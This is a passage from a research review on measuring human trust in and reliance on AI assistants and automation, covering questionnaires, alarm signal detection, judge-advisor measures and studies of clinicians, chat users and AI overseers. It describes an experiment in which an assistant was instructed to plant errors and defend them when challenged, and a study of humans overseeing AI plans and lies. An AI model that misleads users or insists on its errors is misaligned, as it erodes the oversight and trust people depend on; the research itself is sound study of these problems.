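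Risk also complicates these questionnaires, because trust as Lee and See define it requires some vulnerability. Participants rated the video of the good chatbot at 8 out of 100 for riskiness and the video of the good car at 39. When people have almost nothing to lose, they may be rating how impressed they are rather than how much they trust the system.

McGrath and colleagues tested the scale with written descriptions of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant, a medical app and a flight-booking app. People reported less trust in versions where the system performed poorly or treated the user unfairly. Their trust scores also predicted whether they said they would follow the system's recommendations. In the first study, no other factor improved that prediction once trust was taken into account. Part of this link may come from people answering two sets of similar questions within minutes of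 each other.

They also produced a three-statement version, in which people rate only their confidence in the assistant, its reliability and how far they can trust it. It performed about as well as the full scale and is short enough to repeat during a task, so it is useful for studying how trust changes, for example when an assistant makes a mistake or its maker replaces the model. It has no statement about deception or integrity. People still reported lower trust on it when a system behaved unfairly, but a researcher could not tell from the score that unfairness was the reason.

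Some researchers think that trust in language models needs its own scale. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) developed one in *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, based on research into trust between colleagues. They first tested it on simulated answers from GPT-4, then gave it to 1,000 Americans, of whom 521 had used a language model. The final version has six statements in two groups, which they call closeness and reliance. They measured reliance through people's answers about their attitudes and habits, without observing their behaviour. The two groups correlated at 0.94, so it is doubtful that they measure different things.

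Several of the statements are also hard to interpret. Agreeing with "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine" raises a person's trust score, though it describes someone who keeps control. Another statement is about spending a lot of time improving one's prompts, which may reflect enthusiasm or a job that requires it. People who had never used a language model could hardly agree with that one, so their much lower overall scores (7.4 against 14.6) are unsurprising.

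De Duro and colleagues dropped a statement that language models mostly work competently and without hallucinations (made-up content) because it did not belong clearly to either group, and they regard it as redundant. However, it was their most useful statement for research on calibration, since a researcher can check it against the model's actual performance. The new scale suits studies of how attached people feel to language models, but it is no better than the Jian scale for finding out whether people trust them too much.

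### Ratings set beside behaviour

None of these three validation projects recorded what people did with an AI system. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) did compare trust ratings with behaviour, but it used conventional automation, and the ratings matched behaviour poorly. In four trials of about five minutes each, 17 US Army aviators did four computer tasks at once, including tracking a target and managing resources. They could switch on automation for any of the tasks, and it was designed to be 70% reliable in some trials and 90% in others. They rated their general tendency to trust automation beforehand and completed the Jian scale after each trial.

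Aviators who were generally more trusting gave higher scores on the Jian scale. But neither general trust nor the Jian score predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they switched it on themselves or whether they did so when prompted. They were, however, more likely to hand over tracking and resource management to the automation, since both need constant attention, and they followed prompts more often when they reported a heavier workload. Using the automation improved their results by about one point for every additional 10% of the time it was on.

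This is a good reason to be cautious about trust scores, but it does not show that trust has no effect. The study had only 17 people. In a simple comparison between that many people, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link, although the repeated trials helped somewhat. The aviators also used the automation about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels were good enough for someone with four jobs to do. In the pasteurisation plant, people had more freedom to act on their distrust.

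An office worker with a deadline is probably more like the aviators. They may accept an assistant's draft, whatever they think of it, because they have three more to write. Someone planning a holiday at leisure has more room to act on their trust, so their ratings may predict their behaviour better. No study described here has compared the two.

General attitudes can also mislead. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people completed a questionnaire about their potential for complacency, then watched for failures in automation whose reliability stayed constant. Those who scored high for complacency detected 53.4% of the failures, and those who scored low detected only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine. An employer who used such a questionnaire to choose people to supervise AI agents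 might well choose the wrong ones.

### What trust scores are good for

Critics can object that these questionnaires do not measure appropriate reliance, which is what matters for safety. Two people might each receive 100 answers from an assistant, 90 of them right, and both rate their trust in it at 6 out of 7. If one accepts the 90 right answers and rejects the 10 wrong ones, while the other accepts all 100, only a record of what they did with each answer distinguishes them. Researchers can often get such a record, and trust ratings may not even predict how much people use the machine, so it is fair to ask why researchers should use the questionnaires at all.

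The best argument for asking about trust is that it helps to explain why people take up a system or give it up. With a questionnaire, unlike with usage logs, researchers can reach people who never opened an assistant and ask others why they stopped. Some evidence also comes from workplaces. Lee and See cite research in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. They also cite Shoshana Zuboff's field study of factories, in which operators who had used computers before trusted computerised systems more and were more willing to accept them.

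The evidence for this reply is still limited for AI assistants. McGrath and colleagues showed that trust predicts what people say they would do, but they acknowledge that people do not always act on their intentions. Even if the reply is right, the main objection holds, because a person may adopt an assistant enthusiastically and then believe everything it writes. On present evidence, a trust score is a reasonable way to study adoption but a poor substitute for observing whether people catch mistakes. Researchers could easily test its value for studying adoption by giving the three-statement scale to new users of an assistant and checking who still uses it six months later.

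## Responding to alarms and advice

Researchers can test whether people catch a machine's mistakes by recording how people respond to its alarms and advice. Alarms are the simpler case because they either sound or stay silent. The mathematics for judging alarms also works for judging how people handle advice.

### How well an alarm detects trouble

Suppose a monitor watches a pump for faults. If it sounds during a fault, that is a hit, and if it stays silent, a miss. If it sounds while the pump is fine, that is a false alarm. The hit rate, H, is the share of faults during which the alarm sounds, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of fault-free periods during which it sounds. Signal detection theory turns the two rates into two other figures:

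d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the monitor distinguishes faults from normal operation. At a d′ of 0, the monitor is no more likely to sound during a fault than at any other time. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence it takes to set off the alarm. It is negative for a monitor that sounds readily and positive for one that rarely sounds.

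Suppose the pump runs for 10,000 hours and is faulty in 100 of them. A monitor with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has a c of 0 and a d′ of 3.29, which is very good. But it sounds in 95 faulty hours and 495 normal ones, so only 16% of its alarms are genuine. The engineers could raise the threshold until the false-alarm rate is 1%. This leaves d′ unchanged but raises c to 0.68 and lowers the hit rate to 83%. Now 46% of alarms are genuine, but the monitor misses 17 faults instead of 5. To reduce both misses and false alarms, the engineers need a monitor with a higher d′.

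Researchers have used signal detection theory to assess people, medical tests and automated processes, according to *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025). A perfect score causes a problem because z is infinite at rates of 0 and 1. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, and used a standard correction that adds half a hit and one trial. With this correction, someone who catches all 20 errors in a test has a hit rate of 20.5/21, or 97.6%.

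### Compliance with alarms and reliance on silence

The engineer and psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is doing what the alarm calls for when it sounds. Reliance, in the narrow sense that alarm researchers use, is taking no action while it is silent. A driver with a blind-spot light complies by staying in lane when the light is on, and relies on it when it is off by changing lanes without looking over their shoulder.

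Researchers measure compliance by how often and how quickly people respond to alarms. They measure reliance by how often people check the underlying data while the alarm is silent, or by how many of the alarm's misses they catch. Both measures have to be compared with the alarm's accuracy, since ignoring an alarm that is nearly always false may be sensible.

In the simplest account, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested this in a 2007 paper, in which 32 students did a tracking task while monitoring a system with an automated aid. Misses seemed to affect only reliance, but false alarms affected both and did more damage to overall performance. One possible reason is that people notice every false alarm but may not notice a miss. Designers who set an alarm to sound at the slightest sign of trouble may therefore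 also make people less willing to rely on it when it is silent.

A chat assistant's warning that it may be wrong works rather like an alarm. If the assistant warns about some answers, users may assume the others are safe. If it attaches the same warning to everything, the warning has a d′ of 0, so users have good reason to ignore it. Researchers could measure compliance and reliance separately by planting errors in answers with and without warnings.

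### Omission and commission errors

Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied both kinds of dependence under the name automation bias. An omission error is a failure to act because the aid gave no alert, as when the officers of the Royal Majesty sailed on while their position alarm stayed silent. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it against other information.

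*Automation*, a report for NASA on this research, compared people who faced the same events in the same tasks with and without an automated aid. The aid itself led to omission errors, so they were not only due to a general tendency to be complacent. But people with the aid did modestly better when it made no error. An average over all events could therefore hide the harm in the few where the aid failed.

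Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tried two remedies. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and two-person crews made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. It makes sense that training helped only with commission errors, since people can check a wrong instruction but have no prompt to look when the automation fails to alert them.

In another experiment, Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. Telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though they may just be more careful people. Some pilots also remembered seeing cues that had not been there.

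AI assistants can lead users to make both kinds of error. When an assistant reviews a contract, the user makes a commission error by deleting a harmless clause because the assistant objected to it, and an omission error by signing despite a harmful clause that the assistant overlooked. Most studies of AI advice give people an answer to accept or reject, so they test mainly for commission errors. This is a serious gap for tasks like document review, where training may not help people notice what the assistant missed.

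Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explaining an AI's advice is often not enough to reduce automation bias or improve accuracy. They consider designs that get people to check the advice more promising. They also cite earlier research in which people were more likely to trust automation too much when its work was harder to verify.

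### How many alarms people can handle

Even accurate alarms become useless if there are too many of them. In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms. Under EEMUA 191, an industry guide that many process plants follow, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in normal running is very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood under ISA-18.2, a standard for alarm systems.

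These limits apply to the operator's load. A plant can meet them and still have operators who ignore every alarm, so engineers also need data on compliance. The figures do not transfer directly to AI assistants, whose users can usually take their time, but the idea of a limit applies to warnings in a chat and to an agent's requests for approval.

An experiment by Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, suggests that the amount of advice matters even when the advice is good. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions. An AI advised one group on every decision and the other on only a random selection, and the second group knew that it advised selectively. All the advice was sound, and participants never learned whether they had decided correctly.

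People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice when the AI held some back. When the AI always gave advice, they accepted less of it as the experiment went on. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this decline to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's view with one's own. People who thought they knew little tended to accept less when the AI sometimes withheld advice. An average over everyone would have hidden these opposite effects. The experiment included no bad advice, so it cannot show whether either group would have spotted it.

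### First answer, advice, final answer

People who receive advice often already have an opinion, so a final answer that matches the advice does not show that the advice changed anything. Psychologists therefore use the judge-advisor design, in which a participant answers a question, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. The researcher compares both answers and the advice with the right answer.

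In this invented example, a claims handler advised by an AI assistant decides whether each of 100 insurance claims is valid. Every answer is yes or no, so when both are wrong about a claim, they gave the same answer.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Decisions | What the handler did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 58 | Kept a right answer that the advice supported |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Dropped a right answer that the advice supported |
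| Right | Wrong | Right | 3 | Resisted wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 9 | Gave up a right answer |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 16 | Accepted a correction |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Refused a correction |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Found the right answer despite wrong advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Shared the assistant's mistake |

The handler was right 70 times before the advice and 77 times after it. The assistant was right 80 times. The next table applies the usual measures to these decisions and shows what a researcher needs to calculate each one. For d′, the signal is a wrong answer from the assistant, so rejecting wrong advice is a hit and rejecting right advice is a false alarm.

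| Measure | Definition | Result | First answer needed? | Right answer needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the advice, out of all decisions | 91/100 = 91% | No | No |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the advice, out of first answers that differed from it | 25/34 = 74% | Yes | No |
| Weight of advice | Distance from first to final answer, divided by distance from first answer to advice | 0.74 on average | Yes | No |
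| Overreliance | Wrong advice accepted, out of all wrong advice | 17/20 = 85% | No | Yes |
| Underreliance | Right advice rejected, out of all right advice | 6/80 = 7.5% | No | Yes |
| Relative AI reliance | Corrections accepted, out of wrong first answers that met right advice | 16/22 = 73% | Yes | Yes |
| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept, out of right first answers that met wrong advice | 3/12 = 25% | Yes | Yes |
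| d′, all decisions | z(3/20) − z(6/80) | 0.40 | No | Yes |
| d′, initial disagreements only | z(3/12) − z(6/22) | −0.07 | Yes | Yes |

Weight of advice is designed for numerical estimates. If someone guesses that a journey is 200 km, an assistant says 300 and the person settles on 250, they have moved 50 km of the 100 km towards the advice, so the weight is 0.5. With yes-or-no answers, the weight is 1 if the person switches and 0 if they don't. It is undefined when the first answer already matched the advice, so the average equals the switch fraction.

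### Where the measures disagree

The handler had already agreed with the assistant on 66 claims before seeing its advice, so the agreement fraction of 91% overstates how much the advice influenced the handler's decisions.

The 85% overreliance figure also needs careful interpretation, because 8 of the 17 wrong decisions were mistakes the handler had made unaided. Some researchers define overreliance as the number of right answers people abandon for wrong advice, divided by the number of cases where they initially disagreed with the advice. That definition gives 9/34, or 26%. Readers comparing overreliance figures between papers need to check the denominators first.

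The handler scores well on relative AI reliance because they accepted 73% of the assistant's corrections, but they also gave up 75% of their right answers when it contradicted them. In disagreements they followed the assistant about three times in four whether it was right or wrong, so d′ for those decisions is close to 0. The d′ of 0.40 for all decisions comes from the handler's own knowledge of insurance, because the answers they gave before seeing any advice matched the assistant's more often when it was right. Over all decisions c is 1.24, which means that they were very reluctant to reject advice.

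The handler's accuracy still rose by seven points. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) explains how, with a model that treats taking advice as signal detection. If the person is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, and their errors are independent, then:

final accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)s + (1 − p)qr

Here r is relative AI reliance and s is relative self-reliance. The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right, the second covers cases where the person resists wrong advice, and the third covers cases where the person accepts a correction. With the handler's figures, the sum is 0.56 + 0.035 + 0.175, or 77%. If the handler accepted all the AI's advice, r would be 1, s would be 0, and accuracy would be 80%. When an AI is more accurate than its user, following it more often raises accuracy even if the user cannot tell good advice from bad.

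Real experiments show the same thing. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the study found no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Both results would be expected if the examples mainly made people readier to accept advice of any quality, and reporting only one of them would have been misleading.

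### What researchers measure in practice

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for experiments that directly measured appropriate reliance on AI and found 22. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance. Ten reported relative AI reliance and 9 reported relative self-reliance. The agreement fraction and the switch fraction were each reported in 8.

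They divide the field into three camps. Ten studies followed what they call the traditional view, comparing the final decision with the advice and ignoring the first answer. Ten used the two relative measures. The other two followed the "dominance" view, considering all eight patterns and whether the technology's influence did good or harm. The camps classify the same behaviour differently. For example, when the person and the assistant make the same mistake from the start, it counts as overreliance under the traditional view but is excluded from the relative measures.

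Twenty of the 22 studies used laypeople or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Most tasks, such as classifying birds or hotel reviews, had a fixed set of answers. Raees and Papangelis say that researchers have hardly explored how to measure reliance on generative AI, whose outputs often have no single right answer and let users do more than accept or reject them.

### Agreement without influence among clinicians

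Studies of specialists show especially clearly why the first answer matters. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) applied a large set of measures to four studies of more than 300 clinicians. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then made a final diagnosis.

In one study, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in X-rays. In another, 12 radiologists looked for knee injuries in MRI scans. Final diagnoses agreed with the AI 72% of the time for X-rays and 71% for MRI, so by this measure the two groups relied on it about equally. Campagner and colleagues also calculated an influence index, which is the rise in agreement with the AI from the first diagnosis to the final one, corrected for chance. It was 0.27 for X-rays and zero for MRI.

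The radiologists agreed with the AI because both were usually right. They were 79% accurate unaided, and the AI was 80% accurate. Two judges with those accuracies and independent errors would agree on about 67% of yes-or-no cases without communicating. The radiologists changed 6% of their diagnoses after seeing the advice, compared with 24% for the orthopaedists.

Campagner and colleagues also calculated an odds ratio comparing how often clinicians rejected a correction with how often they accepted one. It was 6.94 for the radiologists reading MRI scans and 0.20 for the orthopaedists reading X-rays, so the radiologists' problem was underreliance. An employer that saw only the 71% agreement might well have worried about overreliance. The X-ray figures come from only seven people and 12 images, so they are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a description of orthopaedists in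 general.

When a clinician's first diagnosis already matches the advice, there is no reason to switch, but the advice may still affect the clinician's confidence. Campagner and colleagues therefore also used ratings of confidence before and after the advice. They count a rise in confidence as appropriate when the clinician and the AI are both right, and a fall as appropriate when both are wrong. This approach uses decisions that the relative measures discard, but a fall in confidence does not help the patient if the clinician still makes the wrong diagnosis.

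### Advice and "I don't know"

The eight patterns don't include declining to answer, which in practice is often the best response to a hard question. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. Some could see answers from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose the questions because this model nearly always got them wrong.

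In three of the experiments, some participants gained $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table gives the average share of questions that people declined.

| Experiment | How the advice appeared | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, live | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | On request, pre-recorded | 44% | 3% | – | – |
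| 2 | On request, pre-recorded | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | On request, with reminders of the stakes | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | Automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

With access to the AI, people almost stopped saying "I don't know". With no money at stake, they were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without the AI. The second experiment also measured confidence, which rose from an average of 30 to 76 out of 100. People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

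Making wrong answers cost money helped a little. People who could ask for advice did so less often, and people with the AI got more answers right, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants could not have known that the experimenters had picked questions to defeat the model. Someone whose assistant is usually right about films has a reason to believe its answer about a turtle. The experiments also cannot show how well people tell good advice from bad. Almost none of the advice was right, so researchers cannot estimate how often people would wrongly reject right advice, which they need to calculate d′. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be smaller when the AI is usually right.

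The sharp drop in how often people declined to answer is still an important finding, and measures that record only whether people accept or reject advice would miss it. Researchers can easily add an "I don't know" option to a test of an AI assistant and report how often people use it. If they forced those answers into one of the eight patterns, they would count an honest admission of ignorance as a mistake.

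### Flat accuracy and fewer caught errors

People who oversee AI systems need to be right mainly when the AI is wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested this on tasks that resemble AI oversight, such as judging whether an AI's plan is unsafe or whether it has lied. Sampura Research led the project, with authors from institutions including Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, and used the most common answer among three people as the human answer.

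One group worked alone. A second saw up to three candidate answers from the model Claude Sonnet, in random order, each with a short reason. A third used an assistant based on Google's Gemini that split each question into smaller ones and filled in the parts where its confidence was high.

| | Working alone | With candidate answers | With split questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% right | 61.7% right | 64.5% right |
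| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% right | 20.6% right | – |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% right | – | 21.8% right |

With candidate answers, people caught far fewer of the models' errors, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy fell by 16.1 points on the questions Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right. Because Sonnet was right on 65.3% of questions, the rise added about 4.8 points to overall accuracy and the fall subtracted about 5.6.

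People working alone were right about unsafe plans for AI agents 89.7% of the time. Accuracy on these plans fell to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with split questions, while accuracy on safe plans rose. Offering several candidates did not protect people from the model's mistakes either. On a set of questions about AI deception, when the model's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time.

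This is good evidence that overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight, but weaker evidence that the assistance caused the loss. The groups took part in separate studies, and Shi and colleagues cannot confirm that people were assigned to the groups at random. In addition, "wrong" refers to the answer a model gave by itself, which was not always the answer people saw. On two sets of questions, that model could search the web but the assistant could not.

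Small choices in data processing can produce false results of the same size. On one set of questions, Shi and colleagues' software at first discarded 25.8% of the answers from people working alone because of how they had typed them, but only 0.08% of the answers from people with split questions. Before the researchers fixed this, the difference accounted for most of the apparent benefit of splitting the questions.

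### The cost of needing a right answer and a first answer

Researchers can measure appropriate reliance only on questions with a known right answer. Shi and colleagues considered more than 40 collections of questions and kept eight. They rejected some because models already answered nearly every question correctly, and others because their only grader was another language model that nobody had validated.

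An answer key also has to be more accurate than the AI. Suppose an assistant is right on 95 questions out of 100, and the key is wrong on five of those 95. The key then marks ten answers as wrong, but five of them are right. A user who sensibly accepts those five answers is counted as overreliant. Shi and colleagues required keys to be at least 90% accurate. That is workable for models that are wrong a third of the time but would be far too loose for one that is wrong 5% of the time. As assistants improve, researchers will need more accurate keys. They will also find fewer natural errors to test people with, so they will have to plant more.

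Asking people for a first answer has a different drawback, which is that it changes how they behave. Someone who has committed to an answer may defend it, or may have thought hard enough to notice that the advice is wrong. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for people's judgement before showing them advice as a possible way to improve oversight. If this reduces overreliance, a test that uses it may underestimate how much people overrely on the assistant when they go straight to it. Yet 20 of Raees and Papangelis's 22 studies used designs with more than one step.

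Many people also use an assistant because they don't have an answer. A user who wants a cover letter or code is unlikely to write a version first, so researchers will often have no initial answer against which to measure change.

The best substitute is a separate group that does the same tasks without the AI, as in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. People can then use the assistant normally, and the comparison shows how many errors they would have avoided unaided. It gives only an average, so researchers cannot tell which individuals gave up a right answer. It also requires both groups to answer the same questions, but real users choose their own, often in conversations with no single piece of advice to accept or reject.

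## Reliance on conversations and open-ended answers

Agreement, switching and the relative measures all assume that an assistant gives one piece of advice, which the person then accepts or rejects. Many conversations with a chat assistant include no such decision. In their 2025 paper on overreliance, revised in 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this problem to three features of language models: people use them over many turns, their answers can be partly right, and they serve almost any purpose.

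### Where the older measures break down

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to take a job in another city. The assistant asks about the salary and the commute, and after ten messages the user decides to go. The assistant never recommended anything, but its questions influenced what the user thought about, and neither of them mentioned the pension. A researcher measuring reliance has no advice to compare with the decision. The user may not have had an initial answer either, because they formed an opinion during the conversation.

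Reliance is also hard to measure when a text is only partly right. Suppose an assistant summarises a medicine leaflet in ten sentences, one of which gives the wrong dose. The user cuts four sentences, rewords three and keeps the wrong dose. They have changed most of the summary but accepted the one part that could hurt somebody. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people can rely on a word, a sentence or the general direction of an answer. They also ask how to classify someone who agrees with the assistant's argument for one option but chooses the other.

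Overreliance, as researchers usually define it, requires a wrong answer, so the definition doesn't fit every use of an assistant. An assistant can get the year of a treaty wrong, but a reader can only like or dislike a limerick for a birthday card, and there may be no correct advice about a quarrel with a sister.

Researchers can partly solve this by splitting a summary into separate claims, checking each one and applying the older measures claim by claim. This is slow but works for factual text. It does not work for omissions, such as the pension that nobody mentioned.

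### Substitutes for accepting and rejecting

Ibrahim and colleagues propose recording several other measures, including edit distance. This is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one text into another, usually divided by the length of the longer text. A small distance between the assistant's text and the user's final version suggests heavy reliance.

Edit distance is easy to calculate, but it doesn't show which changes matter. In an invented example, an assistant writes "Take 50 mg twice a day" when the correct dose is 5 mg. One user deletes the zero, which is one change in 22 characters, or a distance of 0.05. Another writes "Take 50 mg morning and night", which takes 13 changes in 28 characters, or 0.46. By this measure, the user who caught the error relied on the assistant far more than the one who missed it. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest software that compares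 the meaning of sentences and paragraphs. Such software would handle the harmless rewording better, but might well rate the two doses as nearly the same.

For long conversations, researchers can also track adoption over the whole session, recording at each turn how much the user takes from the assistant and whether its early suggestions anchor later decisions. But it is hard to tell where an idea came from. If the assistant suggests a dispute-resolution clause for a contract and the user adds it, the log doesn't show whether the user would have thought of it anyway.

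Checking behaviour is a third candidate. A researcher can record whether people open the sources an assistant cites, and plant errors to see whether their checks catch them. But an expert may spot a mistake without opening a source, and someone else may open one without reading it. Checks made on paper or by phone do not appear in the log. Even a complete record would not show how much checking was enough, since that depends on the stakes and on how often the assistant is wrong.

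The most ambitious proposal is to ignore the text and measure outcomes, immediately for factual questions and days or weeks later for advice or plans. With this method, Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance as relying on the model and not achieving the desired outcome, and underreliance as not relying on it and failing when relying on it would have worked.

These definitions can apply to advice about a career or a quarrel, but they don't separate judgement from luck. Someone who prepares for an interview with an assistant's excellent help and loses the job to an internal candidate counts as overreliant, while someone who follows terrible advice and gets the job anyway counts as having relied appropriately. The definition of underreliance avoids part of this problem because it depends on what would have happened otherwise, but logs don't record that. A randomly assigned comparison group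 could be used to estimate it, but only on average.

### Signs of overreliance in chat logs

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that goes with undetected errors. They gave 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, three kinds of task to do with a chat assistant based on GPT-4, with a limit of 15 minutes per task. In a quiz, people ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the assistant and once alone. They also summarised a 700-word article about sneezing and collected information for a trip to Copenhagen.

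The researchers instructed the assistant to give a wrong ranking in the quiz and planted 11 errors for the summary and 20 for the trip. They also told it to defend its errors if anyone objected. For the summary and the trip, a person's overreliance score was the share of planted errors that reached their final text. For the quiz, the score was how much worse the person did with the assistant than without it, scaled against the other participants.

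A browser extension recorded scrolling, mouse movements, key presses, copying, pasting and pauses. Software cut these records into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar ones. Liu and colleagues kept the 54 groups whose overreliance scores held up on data set aside for testing. Eighteen of these were associated with significantly high or low overreliance. The researchers then read typical examples and described five patterns.

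| Behaviour | Task | People who missed more errors | People who missed fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, unedited | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits afterwards |
| Reading the task first | Summary, trip | Pattern absent | Scrolled through the task page and paused near the start |
| Consulting the assistant | Quiz | Returned to it for each item, switching pages three or four times in ten seconds | Read its answer, then ranked the items themselves |
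| Editing | Summary | Scrolled quickly, then copied or pasted a long passage | Made small changes in precise places |
| Hesitating before a question | Quiz | Paused for a long time, then typed and retyped a question to the assistant | Pattern absent |

It is harder to tell how strong these links are. Liu and colleagues describe which patterns appeared in high-scoring and low-scoring groups, but say they had too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. Some patterns come from very few people, such as nine for hesitation and seven for returning to the assistant for each item. The data also look larger than they are because the stretches overlap, so one person contributes many nearly identical stretches.

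The scoring method also partly creates the link with copying. An error counts only if it reaches the final text, so someone who pastes whole paragraphs of travel tips will carry over more errors than someone who notes down a few details, even if neither checks anything. The researchers also told participants to use the assistant and designed the tasks so that they would need it to finish in time, so rapid copying may have been a sensible response to the deadline. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure, motivation and expertise could all produce the same behaviour.

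Hesitation is the most useful finding for anyone designing a measure, because it looks like good practice. These participants suspected that something was wrong and questioned the assistant, asking, for example, "But there is no air on the moon?" They then accepted its reply, and one wrote that "it convinced me". A researcher who counted follow-up questions as checking would have given them credit, although they were only checking the assistant against itself, much as the officers of the Royal Majesty checked their GPS position by plotting positions from the same GPS. Follow-up questions may work better in ordinary use, since this assistant was instructed never to back down.

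Logs like these are best used to pick out sessions to examine more closely. Liu and colleagues suggest using the patterns to trigger help, such as highlighting the names and numbers in a passage that someone has just pasted. A wrong guess would delay the user only for a moment, but users would soon ignore a prompt that appeared after every paste.

### Wording and the decision to rely

People's reliance also depends on how an assistant presents itself. Ibrahim and colleagues note that citations, assertive phrasing and a confident tone can make a model seem more authoritative. Rel-A.I., a 2024 framework by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, measures reliance through people's interactions with a model. Liu and colleagues describe the framework as linking overreliance to the subject of the question and how competent the model seems.

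The size of these effects may have changed since the models of 2024, but they still complicate measurement. If a company rewrites an assistant's greeting while improving the model, a rise in reliance could come from either change. To compare two models, researchers therefore have to keep the wording the same or accept that they are comparing whole products. They also need to report results by subject, because people may rely on an assistant heavily for arithmetic and much less for history.

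### Giving the assistant a random opinion

Planted errors can't test reliance when both possible answers are reasonable. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) avoided this problem in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, by choosing the assistant's opinion at random.

The study recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish cause and effect. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory service raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it.

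*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four analytical decisions in the participants' work. Participants could measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs. They could adjust for differences in productivity between farms, or use difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed over time. They could assess the whole membership or only the enrolled farms, and count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. The final recommendation was a fifth decision.

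For each decision, a coin flip determined which option a participant's agent would favour, without the participant knowing. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on the German AI news site KIberblick, the agent's hidden instructions required it to stay honest, leave the data alone and switch to the other option if the data clearly favoured it.

If A and B are the two options, the measure of deference is:

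effect of the lean = share choosing A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when the agent favours B

If participants ignored the agent, the two shares would be the same apart from chance, even if nearly everyone preferred A. If they always followed it, the effect would be 100 percentage points. Because a coin toss decides which way the agent leans, its lean cannot match people's choices merely because both were right, as happened with the radiologists who agreed with an AI they hardly used. The researchers therefore don't need a correct answer to compare against, or a first answer from each participant.

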